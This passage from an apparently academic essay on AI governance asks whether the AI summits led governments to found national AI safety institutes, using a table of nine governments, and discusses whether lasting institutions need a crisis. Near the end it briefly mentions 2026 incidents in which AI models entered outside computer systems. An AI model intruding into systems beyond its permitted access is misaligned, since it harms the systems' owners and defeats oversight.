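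These studies suggest asking three things about an AI institution: what its members would have done without it, whether complying required them to give anything up, and whether they changed their conduct after the rule rather than before. A government may act in anticipation of a rule, so the right starting date is when it first expected one. The same questions apply to company safety frameworks, the best known of which came before the Seoul promise to write them.

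### The spread of national AI institutes

No government had a specialised institute for testing frontier AI at the start of 2023, but by the end of 2025 governments had founded or announced at least nine. The AI summits took place over the same period, but the timing alone does not show that they led to the institutes.

| Government | Earlier plan or body | Institute | Money or body behind it | Stated purpose |
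|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Taskforce on AI models, April 2023 | November 2023 | £100 million to start | Test leading models independently of their developers |
| United States | Voluntary framework on AI risk, January 2023; executive order, October 2023 | Announced November 2023 | The standards agency NIST; up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | Evaluate advanced models and support work under the order |
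| European Union | AI Act, under negotiation since 2021 | January 2024 | European Commission | Enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI |
| Japan | Plan announced December 2023 | February 2024 | An existing technology agency | Develop safety tests and work with foreign institutes |
| Singapore | Research centre on digital trust, 2022 | May 2024 | S$50 million, already committed to the centre | Advance the science of AI safety |
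| Canada | Funding announced April 2024 | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Study the risks of advanced AI |
| South Korea | Plan announced at the Seoul summit, May 2024 | November 2024 | A state research institute | Act as a national centre on AI risk |
| France | Existing testing and security agencies | January 2025 | Four existing bodies, with no new legal entity | Coordinate the state's work on evaluating AI |
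| Australia | None specific to frontier AI | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million | Test AI systems and advise on their risks |

The summits can't explain why the British institute exists. The government announced the taskforce that became the institute, along with its funding, about six weeks before it announced the Bletchley summit. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) say in *Global AI governance* that Britain established the institute unilaterally. But hosting the summit may have influenced the institute's purpose. The taskforce's first remit also included building up British AI and encouraging its use, and its focus shifted towards safety while officials were preparing the summit.

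The EU would also have created its AI Office without the summits, because somebody had to enforce the AI Act. Singapore gave a new role to a centre it already funded. In the United States, Biden's executive order had already told NIST to work on testing AI, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later, on the first day of the Bletchley summit. The summit probably influenced the date and perhaps the name, since the British had announced an "AI Safety Institute" the week before.

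Japan is a more likely case of influence. Its government announced its plan for an AI safety institute seven weeks after the Bletchley summit and listed cooperation with the British and American institutes among the new institute's tasks. But Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and had led the work on the Hiroshima code of conduct, so it might have wanted an institute anyway.

A better test is to compare governments that made the same promise. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement on cooperation between their AI safety institutes and similar bodies. By the end of 2025, all of the ten countries but Germany and Italy had founded or announced an institute. Of the other 18 countries at Bletchley, India and China set up looser equivalents in early 2025, but most had nothing similar.

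Von Stein's objection weakens that gap as evidence for the Seoul statement. Britain, the United States and Japan had institutes before they signed, Canada had announced the money for one, and Singapore had its research centre. Of the other five signatories (South Korea, France, Australia, Germany and Italy), three went on to found or announce an institute. That is still a higher rate than among the other 18 countries, but the numbers are tiny. The five are also richer than most of the 18, and Germany and Italy could rely partly on the EU's AI Office.

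South Korea and France had another motive, since each hosted a summit and would have looked unprepared without an institute. South Korea's president promised one at the Seoul summit, and France announced its own less than two weeks before the Paris summit. The summits did influence both countries, but through the attention that came with hosting, so the effect on other signatories would be weaker.

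Australia is the best evidence that signing itself mattered. It signed at Bletchley and Seoul and joined the International Network without having an institute, then announced one, with new funding, 18 months after Seoul. Australian campaigners had used the Seoul commitments to press for an institute. Simmons's argument would predict this, because critics can hold a government to a public promise. However, AI also became much more capable in those 18 months, which might have persuaded ministers even without the promise.

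A common shock could also explain much of the spread elsewhere. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many governments wanted people who could tell them what the new models could do. Taiwan did not take part in the Bletchley summit, yet its digital ministry opened a centre for evaluating AI soon afterwards, in December 2023. Other governments might also have acted without a summit, although Taiwanese officials could have got the idea from news of the British and American institutes.

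Governments gave up little to found the institutes. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls Britain's £100 million over two years significant but notes that major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. France mostly coordinated bodies it already had. No government had to restrain its own companies to found an institute, so by the standard of Downs and colleagues this was shallow cooperation.

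The summits therefore probably had a modest effect. They gave governments a common model to copy and deadlines for announcing something, and they may have led South Korea, France and Australia to set up their institutes sooner. They did not create the first institutes, and there is little evidence that they made any government do something it disliked. Records of budget discussions could provide better evidence. If they showed that Australian officials asked for money because of the Seoul commitments, the case for a real effect would be much stronger than it is from the timing alone.

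### Will lasting institutions need a crisis?

Chatham House argues that a substantive and lasting international system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes clearly more politically damaging than coordinating. It says that neither the United States nor China will currently accept enforceable limits, that international bodies lack power, and that companies know far more than the officials who might regulate them. Roberts and colleagues see many of the same obstacles but recommend strengthening the existing institutions and the links between them.

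The Chernobyl convention is consistent with both views. It took an accident to make governments accept binding rules, but without an existing agency and its guidelines they might have taken longer or agreed on less.

A better test would compare how members of existing institutions and non-members respond to the same AI accident. If only the crisis matters, both groups should respond equally quickly and firmly. Institutionalists would expect members to agree sooner, because they already have contacts, shared methods and draft texts. For example, after an accident with an AI agent, researchers could check whether the Network's members adopted a common reporting rule before equally exposed countries outside it, and whether they took the wording from earlier Network guidance. Even then, members might have moved faster because they already cared more about AI risk, so the comparison would need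 non-members with similar records on AI risk.

The timing of the US-China dialogue gives some early evidence. The two governments agreed to hold it in May 2026, before the summer's incidents in which AI models entered outside computer systems, so those incidents cannot explain the decision to talk. They may help to explain why the governments added an incident channel in September. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so supporters of the crisis view can say that it has not yet been tested. They would have to give up the strongest version of their view if Washington and Beijing accepted a burdensome, verified limit before any disaster. Institutionalists would face a similar problem if a disaster came and governments ignored the forums they had built.
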